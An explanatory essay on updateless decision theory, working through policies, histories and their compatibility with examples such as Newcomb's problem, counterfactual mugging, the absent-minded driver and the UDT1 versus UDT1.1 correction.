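# Updateless decision theory and the compatibility of policies with histories

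## Histories, policies and predictors

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Much of it concerns a single choice at a single moment. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, concerns whole courses of action. Under UDT, an agent should, roughly, follow the policy that was best by its beliefs before it had observed anything. The theory runs into a difficulty once the agent has begun to act, and describing that difficulty requires a few terms shared by philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers.

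### The agent and its environment

An agent here is anything that alternates between acting and observing, such as a person or a chess program. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the usual notation. At each step t, the agent takes an action a and then receives an observation e. A history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of everything the agent has done and observed so far. A policy is a function that maps each history that might arise to the agent's next action. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, in which the history fully determines the action, and "policy" without qualification means a deterministic one.

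The environment is whatever produces the observations. In the simplest models it is also a function, which takes the history and the latest action and returns either the next observation or a probability for each possible one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this arrangement to a video game, where button presses go in, pixels come out, and the player sits outside the machine. The player may well not know which game it is playing. Before it sees anything, it therefore has a prior, which is a probability for each environment it considers possible.

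A small case shows how the pieces fit. A street vendor has room in her cart for one kind of goods. Umbrellas bring in $100 on a wet day, ice cream brings in $60 on a dry day, and the wrong goods bring in nothing. Her prior gives wet and dry an equal chance. Before she loads the cart she may buy a forecast for $10, and the forecaster is right 80% of the time on wet and dry days alike. A decision tree lays out her choices and the points where chance enters, with her average takings, less the price of the forecast, at the end of each branch:

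```
start
├── buy the forecast
│   ├── hear "rain" (probability 0.5)
│   │   ├── load umbrellas    $70
│   │   └── load ice cream     $2
│   └── hear "sun" (probability 0.5)
│       ├── load umbrellas    $10
│       └── load ice cream    $38
└── buy nothing
    ├── load umbrellas        $50
    └── load ice cream        $30
```

These figures come from conditioning on evidence and taking expected utilities. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. Under the standard rule for learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls conditionalisation, an agent who becomes certain of B should adopt its old probabilities given B as its new ones. When the vendor hears "rain", her probability for a wet day rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. An expected utility is an average of how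 good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is money, the expected utility of umbrellas after "rain" is 0.8 × $100 less the $10 she paid, or $70.

She may have to act in four situations: at the start, after "rain", after "sun", and after buying no forecast. Each offers two actions, so she has sixteen policies. Under the best two, she buys the forecast and loads whatever suits it, for an expected $54, compared with $50 under the best policy without the forecast. These two policies differ only in what she would load if she had bought no forecast, which each policy specifies even though she never reaches that situation by following it.

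### Newcomb's problem

The weather and the forecast don't depend on what sort of vendor she is. Everitt and colleagues call a model dualistic when the environment has no information about the agent apart from its actions, and they consider this assumption accurate for a program playing chess or Go. The assumption often fails elsewhere. Employers try to predict whether an applicant will be trustworthy, parents try to predict their children's intentions, and anyone who has a program's source code may be able to predict its behavior very well.

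The standard example of an agent facing a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs as follows.

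| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks acts by their effects. The prediction has already been made, and the agent can't change it. Under either prediction, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so on this theory the agent should take both.

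An agent using evidential decision theory conditions on its own act as it would on any other fact. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this choice and that the box contains the million, so the agent should take only that box.

The two theories differ in a single term. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the box is full given the act, while causal decision theory uses the probability that it is full whatever the act. Everitt and colleagues consider a predictor that errs 1% of the time and an agent that begins with even odds on the contents. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. By the causal calculation, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, and this $1,000 gap is the same for any starting odds. With these payoffs, evidential decision theory favours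 taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Later writers often make the predictor perfect, and many call it Omega. An agent facing Omega can never end up with $1,001,000 or with $0, and some philosophers conclude from this that the choice is plainly between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Causal decision theorists disagree, arguing that an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both, even though the prediction was certain to be right.

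Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of respondents favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one; in 2020 the figures were 39.0% and 31.2%. Those who take one box point out that they end up richer. The usual reply is that Newcomb's problem is an odd case that rewards irrational behaviour, so ending up richer doesn't mean they chose well.

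### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Some of the dispute is about what the agent is choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can grant that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition. But the theorist can still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. These judgments are consistent because the first is about a way of acting that the agent settles beforehand, and the second is about an act performed after the boxes are filled.

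Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which it will owe $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The contract makes taking one box the better act, and the predictor foresees this, so the agent ends up with $700,000. Without the contract, by its own estimate, it could expect $501,000. It has paid $300,000 to make itself take one box, which it could have done without paying. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it was going to take one box anyway.

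Decision theorists call a judgment ex ante if the agent makes it before any observation, and ex post if the agent makes it after the observations so far. An agent is dynamically consistent when its ex ante and ex post judgments agree. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, defines the property as agreement between the agent's preferences over plans for various contingencies and its preferences once one of those contingencies arises. An agent fails to be dynamically consistent if, for example, it plans to do one thing after a certain observation but does something else when it makes that observation.

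The vendor is dynamically consistent, and it is worth seeing why. The value of a policy that buys the forecast is

P("rain") × (value of what she loads after "rain") + P("sun") × (value of what she loads after "sun").

What she loads after "rain" affects only the first product and doesn't change how likely she is to hear "rain". She can therefore find the best policy by maximizing each product separately. If she instead waits until she hears "rain", conditions on it and ignores "sun", she arrives at the same action. For problems of this kind, it makes no difference whether an agent chooses a policy at the start or an action at each step.

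Consistency can break down when what a person wants changes along the way. Ulysses would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home to Ithaca, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he orders the crew to tie him to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a more ordinary case, in which a person always means to save for retirement but, each time the moment to save comes, prefers one more small indulgence.

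Predictors can cause the same breakdown when only the agent's information changes, not what it wants. Everitt and colleagues let the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. Before it looks, the policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box, whatever is in it, has an expected value of $990,000, counting the whole policy as evidence about the prediction. If the agent then looks and sees the million, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. Its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, because it already knows them, so even an evidential agent takes both. The agent foresees this, so it declines to look, although looking is free.

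Hill discusses a second property, which economists call consequentialism (the word has another meaning in ethics). A consequentialist agent considers only the branches of the tree still ahead of it, not how it reached its current position. The vendor can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but the agent that has seen the million cannot, at least if the policy of taking one box really was the best plan. That agent must either act against the plan or let its choice depend on something other than the branches still ahead.

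Histories that never happen can matter even without a machine that reads minds. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game in which Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules reward Bob for stating what he believes, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. Suppose the card is low. If Alice shows it, she loses nothing, which is her best possible result. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that any card she doesn't show is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50¢ on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25¢ every time. Before the deal, she would choose never to show. Once she holds a low card, keeping to that policy costs her 25¢, and she would benefit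 from it only in the history where she drew a high card.

Once the vendor has bought the forecast and heard "rain", eight of her sixteen policies no longer agree with what she has done, because they begin by buying nothing. Of the other eight, some differ only in what she would have loaded after "sun". That difference doesn't affect her earnings now, since neither the weather nor the forecast depends on it. But for Alice, or for an agent facing Newcomb's boxes, what the agent would have done in another situation can affect how much it earns in this one. Since such an agent has already acted, we need to say which policies it is still choosing between and how it should treat the histories that did not happen.

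## What it means for a policy to be compatible with a history

A policy and a history are compatible when every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes at that point. Eight of the vendor's sixteen policies are compatible with buying the forecast and hearing "rain". Four of those are still compatible after she loads umbrellas.

H(π) is the set of histories compatible with a policy π, and Π(h) is the set of policies compatible with a history h, so h belongs to H(π) exactly when π belongs to Π(h). *Sequential Games* (2026), a game theory textbook that calls a policy a "strategy", defines both sets. It also proves that a strategy is compatible with a history exactly when the other players, chance included, could act so as to bring the history about.

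The definition ignores how likely the observations are. A policy of buying the forecast is compatible with hearing "rain" even if this forecaster never forecasts rain. The textbook's result also allows the other players to do anything, whatever the agent's policy is, but what a perfect predictor does depends on that policy. Suppose an agent's policy is to look into Newcomb's opaque box and then take both boxes. This policy is compatible with the history in which the agent looks and sees the million, because looking is the agent's only action in that history. But a perfect predictor would have left the box empty, so an agent with this policy never sees the million. Compatibility is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to lead to a history.

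### Three ways to write a policy

Suppose a doctor tests a patient on Monday, sees a positive or negative result, and then either treats the patient or waits. On Tuesday she tests and chooses again. (Here each observation comes before an action instead of after it, which changes nothing important.) If we write + and − for the results, T for treating, and W for waiting, then +T−W is the history in which she treats after a positive test on Monday and waits after a negative one on Tuesday.

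One way to write her policy is to assign an action to each observation string, meaning each sequence of results she might have seen. The six strings are +, −, ++, +−, −+ and −−. With two possible actions for each, she has 2⁶ = 64 policies.

We can also write the policy on full histories, which include what she did on Monday. Tuesday then has eight situations instead of four, because +T− and +W− are now different. That makes ten situations in all and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

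The doctor could also use a partial policy, which gives actions only for histories that its own earlier actions allow. If she treats after a positive test on Monday, her policy needs an action for +T+ and +T−, but not for +W+ or +W−. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, call such a policy a reduced strategy when it covers every situation the player could reach by following it. For each result on Monday, the doctor chooses one of two actions, then one of two actions for each possible result on Tuesday. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities after + and 8 after −, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 reduced strategies.

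| How she writes the policy | Situations it covers | Number of policies |
|---|---|---|
| On observation strings | 6 | 64 |
| On full histories | 10 | 1,024 |
| As a reduced strategy | 6 of the 10 | 64 |

The reduced strategies correspond one-to-one with the policies on observation strings. The doctor can work out what she did on Monday from her policy and Monday's result, so she loses no information by leaving her own actions out.

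Each policy on observation strings corresponds to sixteen on full histories. Four of the ten situations follow a Monday action that she would not have taken, and a policy can prescribe either action there without changing what she does, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. *Sequential Games* gives the general rule that the number of strategies that behave the same way as a given one is the product of the numbers of actions available at each history that the strategy prevents.

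A partial policy may also stop early. Suppose the doctor has decided only that she will treat if Monday's test is positive. Her instructions run out at −, at +T+ or at +T−, depending on the tests. These three histories are the outcome set of her partial policy. If she follows it, she will pass through exactly one of them, so an ordinary environment gives a probability distribution over the outcome set. If each test is positive half the time, whatever else has happened, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Adding instructions replaces these histories with longer ones, until nothing is left to decide. A partial policy that leaves open only what the agent does after one history is called an off-history policy, and is needed for updating.

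### What each action rules out

On Monday the test is positive. This rules out none of the 64 policies on observation strings, since they all give an action after +. The doctor then treats, which half of them prescribe, so 32 remain. On Tuesday the test is negative, which again rules out none. She waits, and 16 remain. These prescribe the same actions in the two situations she has met and differ in the other four, which are −, −+, −− and ++. Her actions on both days therefore don't show what she would have done after a negative test on Monday.

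In the other direction, each of the 64 policies is compatible with four of the sixteen complete histories, one for each pair of results.

Each action the doctor takes halves the number of compatible policies, but most of a policy stays open. If she goes on for ten days, there are 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046 observation strings and so 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies. Her ten actions settle what she does after ten of those strings, which leaves 2²⁰³⁶ compatible policies.

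Policies compatible with the same history can earn an agent different amounts. In the card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice has four policies, since she may show or hide a low card and show or hide a high one. Suppose she draws a low card and hides it. Two policies are compatible with this history, and they differ only in what she would have done with a high card. If she would have shown it, Bob infers that the hidden card is low, and she loses nothing. If she would have hidden it too, she loses 25¢.

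### Instructions for situations the policy prevents

In Harold Kuhn's 1953 tree model of games, a strategy gives an action for every position where the player might have to move, including positions that the strategy prevents. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that this differs from what we would naturally call a plan. Someone who plans to go by train doesn't usually decide where she would have parked if she had driven. The vendor has only six plans in this everyday sense. She can buy the forecast and respond to it in one of four ways, or skip the forecast and load one of two kinds of goods. Adding instructions for the situations that each plan prevents gives her sixteen policies.

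One reason to keep the extra instructions is that they help a player work out what is best. The vendor prefers to buy the forecast because she expects to earn more with it than without it, and she works out her expected earnings without it by assuming she would then load umbrellas. *Sequential Games* describes this method, called folding back, which works back from the end of the tree and produces an instruction for every position. The textbook also accepts comparing whole plans from the start, without deciding what to do in positions the player won't reach.

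A strategy's instructions for choices it never reaches also matter to other players. In one of the textbook's games, a referee puts a dollar on the table. The first player may take it and end the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the referee adds a second dollar and the second player may take both, and so on in turn up to four dollars. If the second player leaves the four dollars, the first player gets them. A first player whose strategy is to take the dollar at once never faces the choice about three dollars. But taking one dollar is a good idea only if the second player would take two, and whether he should depends on whether she would take three.

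Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading such unused instructions as the other players' beliefs about what she would do if she departed from her plan. They point out that this makes it awkward to say she chooses her strategy, since people don't usually choose what others believe about them. Rubinstein had already argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) that the usual reading of "strategy" doesn't fit how game theorists use the term. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes both the player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

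When there is a predictor, the right way to write a policy depends on what the predictor responds to. If it responds only to what the doctor would do after each string of results, the 64 policies are enough. If it also responds to what she would do on Tuesday after breaking her own rule on Monday, it could treat two of the sixteen versions of a policy differently, so we need all 1,024.

Lists of policies soon become too long to compute with, so game theorists use a more compact description called the sequence form. Romanovskii described it in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it independently in the 1990s. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) define a sequence as a decision point together with an action available there. The doctor has ten decision points and therefore twenty sequences, plus an empty one for when she has not yet acted. The weight of a sequence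 is the probability that she would take its action and all her own earlier actions leading to it, if the tests gave the results along that path.

A deterministic policy gives a sequence a weight of 1 if it prescribes every action in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. The sequence form is then a table of which sequences are compatible with the policy. Each of the doctor's policies gives a weight of 1 to six of the twenty sequences. The sixteen versions that differ only in what they prescribe in situations they prevent have the same sequence form.

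### Why an agent's policy must fit its past

After buying the forecast, the vendor can still think about policies that begin by buying nothing. To conclude that none of these is her policy, we need three premises:

1. Her past actions were outputs of her policy.
2. Her policy is deterministic.
3. Her policy has not changed since she took those actions.

Let a be any action in the history h, and let g be the part of h before a. Her policy at that time produced a when applied to g. A deterministic policy has only one output for g, so that policy prescribes a after g. She still has the same policy, so her present policy does too. The same holds for every action in h, so her present policy belongs to Π(h).

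Players can apply this reasoning to each other. Suppose the second player in the dollar game was sure that the first would take the dollar at once, but the first player leaves it. According to *Sequential Games*, the second player must now give zero probability to every strategy that begins by taking the dollar. The paper explicitly assumes that players carry out the strategies they have in mind.

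A history sometimes contains an action that the person's policy didn't produce, because the person slipped or someone else acted for them. If a nurse gives the treatment against the doctor's orders, we learn nothing about the doctor's policy from the T in the record. We could fix the history by counting the nurse's act as an observation. A slip by the doctor is harder to fix, because we would have to separate what her policy prescribed from what she did.

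The argument causes trouble for an agent that is still working out which policy is best. Suppose the vendor buys no forecast and then calculates that the best policies begin by buying one. Given the three premises, neither is her policy. If she insists that one of them is, she must give up a premise, for instance by saying that she made a mistake in carrying out her policy when she didn't buy the forecast. The premises don't settle what she should do next.

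### Randomized and revised policies

Suppose the doctor tosses a fair coin before every decision. Her policy then gives each action a probability of one half, so it doesn't prescribe treating after a positive test, even if she did treat. For such a policy to be compatible with a history, we can only require that it gave every action in the history some chance of happening. Her policy meets this weaker requirement for all sixteen complete histories, so nothing she does could rule it out.

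She could instead randomize once, on Sunday, by drawing one of the 64 deterministic policies from a hat and following it. The three premises hold for the policy she drew, even if she reads each instruction only when she needs it. After a positive test and a treatment on Monday, 32 policies are still possible, each with probability 1/32. Half of them prescribe treatment after a second positive test, so she will treat in that case with probability one half, as she would with the coin.

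This agreement is an instance of a theorem of Kuhn's. For a player who remembers everything she has observed and done, any way of randomizing at each step has a matching way of drawing a deterministic policy at the start, and the reverse is also true. Both give every history the same probability, whatever the other players do. *Sequential Games* gives the rule that connects them:

P(action a after h) = P(the policy is in Π(h) and prescribes a after h) / P(the policy is in Π(h)).

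The rule applies whenever the denominator is above zero. We can therefore usually treat an agent that randomizes as a deterministic agent that doesn't know which policy it drew.

Kuhn's theorem compares the two methods while holding the other players' strategies fixed, which may not be possible if part of the environment responds to the agent's probabilities. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies environments of this kind. In one example, Dorothea cooperates with probability p and thinks that her twin will then cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, which is about 0.27 when p is 1/4. Now suppose that Dorothea instead draws a policy beforehand, "cooperate" with probability 1/4 and "don't cooperate" with probability 3/4, and that her twin responds to the policy she drew. The formula gives the twin a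 5/6 probability of cooperating if she drew "cooperate" and 1/6 if she drew "don't cooperate", for an average of 1/3. Dorothea cooperates with probability 1/4 under both methods, but her twin's probability of cooperating rises from about 0.27 to 1/3 when she draws a policy beforehand.

Learning is usually compatible with the premise that the policy stays the same, because a policy gives an action for each history. A doctor who treats less often after seeing patients recover by themselves may have had the same policy throughout, since the later histories include those recoveries. If a program retrains itself on its own data by a fixed rule, the program and the rule together make up one policy.

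The premise fails if the change comes from outside. An engineer may replace the program, or the doctor may come to want something different for reasons that nothing in the history explains. Her past actions then fit her old policy but don't constrain the new one.

### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting is sometimes harmless. If the doctor remembers Monday's result but not whether she treated, she can work that out from her policy, provided that she followed it and it was deterministic, so that she didn't decide by tossing a coin.

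*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a harder case. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is, because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

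The driver's policy can depend only on what he can tell apart, so it must treat the two intersections alike. The only deterministic policies are therefore "exit", which gets him 0, and "continue", which gets him 1. Neither is compatible with the history he would most like, in which he continues once, then exits and gets home, so Π(h) is empty for that history.

He can do better by randomizing at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

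4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection would give 1.25. If he instead drew one of the two deterministic policies at the bar, his expected payoff would be at most 1. Kuhn's matching fails here because the driver doesn't remember what he has done. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a result due to Isbell: an agent facing only chance, who never confuses two points along the same path, can always do as well with some deterministic policy as by randomizing at each step.

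Suppose the driver follows "continue" anyway. All three premises hold, and a passenger with a good memory could check his policy against the history. The driver can't, because he doesn't know which history he is in.

If the driver's policy is "continue", he reaches both intersections, so at either one he might assign a probability of one half to being at each. Exiting then seems to be worth 2 and keeping to his plan 1, even though he has learned nothing new. He already knew at the bar that he would come to an intersection.

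Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so when he is at an intersection he should assign probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he now chooses a new p for this intersection and any later one, the best value is 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox because the principle that he should keep to the best plan unless his information or preferences change conflicts with the principle that he should maximize his expected payoff given what he now believes, and both are reasonable.

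The result of 1/3 depends on assuming that if the driver changes his mind now, he will follow the new p at the next intersection too. If he instead controls only this one decision and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best plan is stable if each decision belongs to a separate "self".

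Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the paradox to the way the problem is described, and argues that a decision problem can and should be set out so that an agent never confuses two decision points on the same path.

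## How updateless decision theory evaluates a policy

Unlike the absent-minded driver, who learns nothing new on the road, the agent in counterfactual mugging learns something that makes its best plan look bad. Vladimir Nesov posed this problem on the web forum LessWrong in March 2009. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the same forum five months later, with Nesov's problem as his first example.

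### Counterfactual mugging

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads, which Omega can predict without error. The agent first hears of this arrangement after the coin has landed heads. The original version, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), has Omega ask for the money on tails, but Dai swapped the two sides and many later writers do the same.

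Nesov rules out the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't be paying to build a reputation. It also had no chance to bind itself with a contract, because it didn't know about the game until the coin had landed.

The agent has a decision to make in only one situation, so it has two policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante | Value ex post, after heads |
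|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, the expected value of paying is ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. When the coin lands heads, both policies are still compatible with the history, since the agent hasn't acted yet. But heads rules out the history in which the policy of paying yields $10,000.

Causal and evidential agents both condition on heads, so they refuse to pay. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. The evidential agent would promise at any time before it sees how the coin landed, but the causal agent would do so only before Omega examines the agent. After that, the causal agent regards Omega's prediction as fixed and refuses, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin.

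### The rule

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program that receives an input, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. For each possible output, the agent works out how the world program would run if the agent's program returned that output for that input. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai's post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (*Timeline of decision theory*). Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits Dai and Nesov as co-inventors.

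In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the world runs the agent on the input "heads" if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the world runs Omega's prediction of what the agent would do on the same input. The agent's answer to "heads" therefore affects both branches. When the agent receives "heads", it doesn't set the probability of tails to zero, so it counts both branches.

This calculation can favour paying even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Suppose its prediction is right with probability q, whatever the agent's policy is. Paying is then worth −$50 + $5,000q and refusing is worth $5,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

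Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, gives a simplified version of the theory that is easier to write as a formula. A world w settles everything that doesn't depend on the agent, such as how a coin lands. P(w) is the prior probability of that world, and u(w, π) is the utility of what happens there if the agent's policy is π. The value of a policy is

V(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The agent should find a policy π* with the highest value and, after any history h, take the action π*(h). The agent's observations don't appear in the formula for V. They only determine which of the policy's instructions the agent carries out.

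Fallenstein's own example has much higher stakes. Omega asks the agent to choose H or T only if a coin lands heads, which has probability 1/1000. If the agent's policy is to choose H, humanity flourishes if the coin lands heads, but Omega wipes it out if the coin lands tails. A policy of choosing T reverses these outcomes. Humanity therefore flourishes with probability 1/1000 under the first policy and 999/1000 under the second. By the formula, the agent should choose T, even though it already knows that the coin landed heads and that choosing T means the end of humanity.

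In ordinary problems like the vendor's, an agent that follows this rule behaves as if it had updated. Dai shows this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each sequence of colours the agent might have seen. The probability it states after a single red ball affects its score only in the drawing orders that begin with red. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those orders, and the average score is highest when the stated probability matches that frequency. Under the best policy, the agent therefore states 4/9, the same probability it would get by conditioning on the first ball.

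Philosophers had already considered choosing between whole policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the idea to David Gauthier in 1994 and mentions a procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. Barnett explains in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that Meacham's agent ranks policies by the credences it should have had with no evidence at all. This is one answer to which prior an updateless agent should use, but the formula works with any prior.

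### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's original rule chooses an output for the one input the agent has received. He had assumed that outputs chosen this way would together form the best policy, but in 2010 he found a case in which they don't.

Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. If their choices differ, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

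Suppose copy 1 believes that if its program answered A to the input "1", the program would also answer A to the input "2". By symmetry, it believes the same about B, so both answers seem to be worth nothing. Suppose it instead believes that the program would give the opposite answer to "2". Both answers then seem to be worth $10, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

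Dai's correction was to have the agent set its input aside at first and compare whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings are tied for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third row, each copy looks up its number, and copy 1 answers A while copy 2 answers B. This solution relies on the copies having the same program and the same preferences.

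The original rule is now called UDT1 or UDT 1.0, and the corrected one UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both as formulas. Let E be a complete account of how the world programs run, with utility U(E), and let M be the probability the agent gives to E. On receiving the input X, a UDT1 agent chooses the output Y that maximizes

Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

A UDT1.1 agent chooses the mapping f that maximizes

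Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

and then returns f(X). No input appears in the second sum, so the agent can do this calculation once, before it observes anything.

A UDT1 agent could get the $10 if copy 1 started out believing that copy 2 will answer B whatever happens, and copy 2 started out believing that copy 1 will answer A. Each would then choose correctly. But whoever gave them these beliefs would have had to solve the problem already.

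The same failure can occur with one agent and a coin. In an example from the LessWrong wiki, someone shows an agent how a coin landed and offers it $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent that is confident it would take $10 after tails will take $10 after heads, and vice versa. It gets $10, and changing only one choice would leave it with nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four policies and takes $20 in both cases.

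### What the rule leaves open

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) argues that an updateless agent must both choose its decision rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed. Choosing a policy instead of an action isn't enough. In counterfactual mugging, an agent could compare the policies of paying and refusing but first condition on heads. Paying would then be worth −$100, so the agent would refuse.

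They illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor is right 99% of the time and puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing the money. An agent that conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes, like the agent that looked into the opaque box. For an agent that doesn't condition on what it sees, the best policy is to take only the second box when the million is there and both boxes when it isn't. The expected value of this policy is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

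The formula also doesn't specify how to find u(w, π), the utility the agent would get if its policy were π. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can be updateless and still defect here. It has no observations to ignore, and if it considers only physical causes, it will treat the other program's policy as fixed. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider policy selection to be only half of Dai's theory. The other half is that the agent should treat its choice as settling the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, which leads both programs to cooperate.

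This second idea is harder to make precise. A deterministic agent has only one policy, so asking what would happen if it had another means supposing something false about a program's output. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt based on formal proofs. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for a policy and a proof in arithmetic that the outcome follows if the agent has that policy. It chooses the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

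The difficulty is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose "High" earns 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1, and the algorithm is evaluating a simple program that always outputs "Low". Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", it earns 3. The algorithm may then conclude that "Med" is best. This can't happen when the algorithm is evaluating its own choice. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm wouldn't choose some policy, the algorithm could use that proof to choose the policy, and the proof would be wrong.

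An agent that remembers refusing to pay Omega faces a similar difficulty. It can deduce that its policy is not to pay, so it can't consistently suppose that its policy is to pay. One way to avoid this is to compare only the policies in Π(h), those compatible with its history.

### An agent that has kept to the best policy

This limit does not lower the value an agent can achieve if it has always followed the best policy. Let π* be a policy with the highest value V, and suppose the agent has followed it throughout the history h.

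1. Every action in h is the one π* prescribes at that point, so π* is in Π(h).
2. No policy at all has a higher value than π*, so no policy in Π(h) does.
3. Therefore π* is also a best policy in Π(h), and the highest value is V(π*) with or without the limit.

The proof works for any observations and any predictor because V is the same function at every point in the history. An updateless agent is dynamically consistent for the same reason.

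Considering only policies compatible with the agent's history can even help when several policies tie for best. Suppose an agent chooses A or B on Monday and again on Tuesday, and gets $10 only if the choices differ. "A then B" and "B then A" are both best. An agent that chose A on Monday might recalculate on Tuesday, settle on "B then A", and choose A again. If it considers only compatible policies, "A then B" is the only best policy left.

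### After a lapse

Limiting the choice to policies compatible with the agent's history can change what the agent does if it has departed from the best policy, perhaps because it miscalculated. If the street vendor has not bought a forecast, her two best policies differ on what she should load, and they have equal value. Among the policies compatible with what she did, the best are those in which she loads umbrellas.

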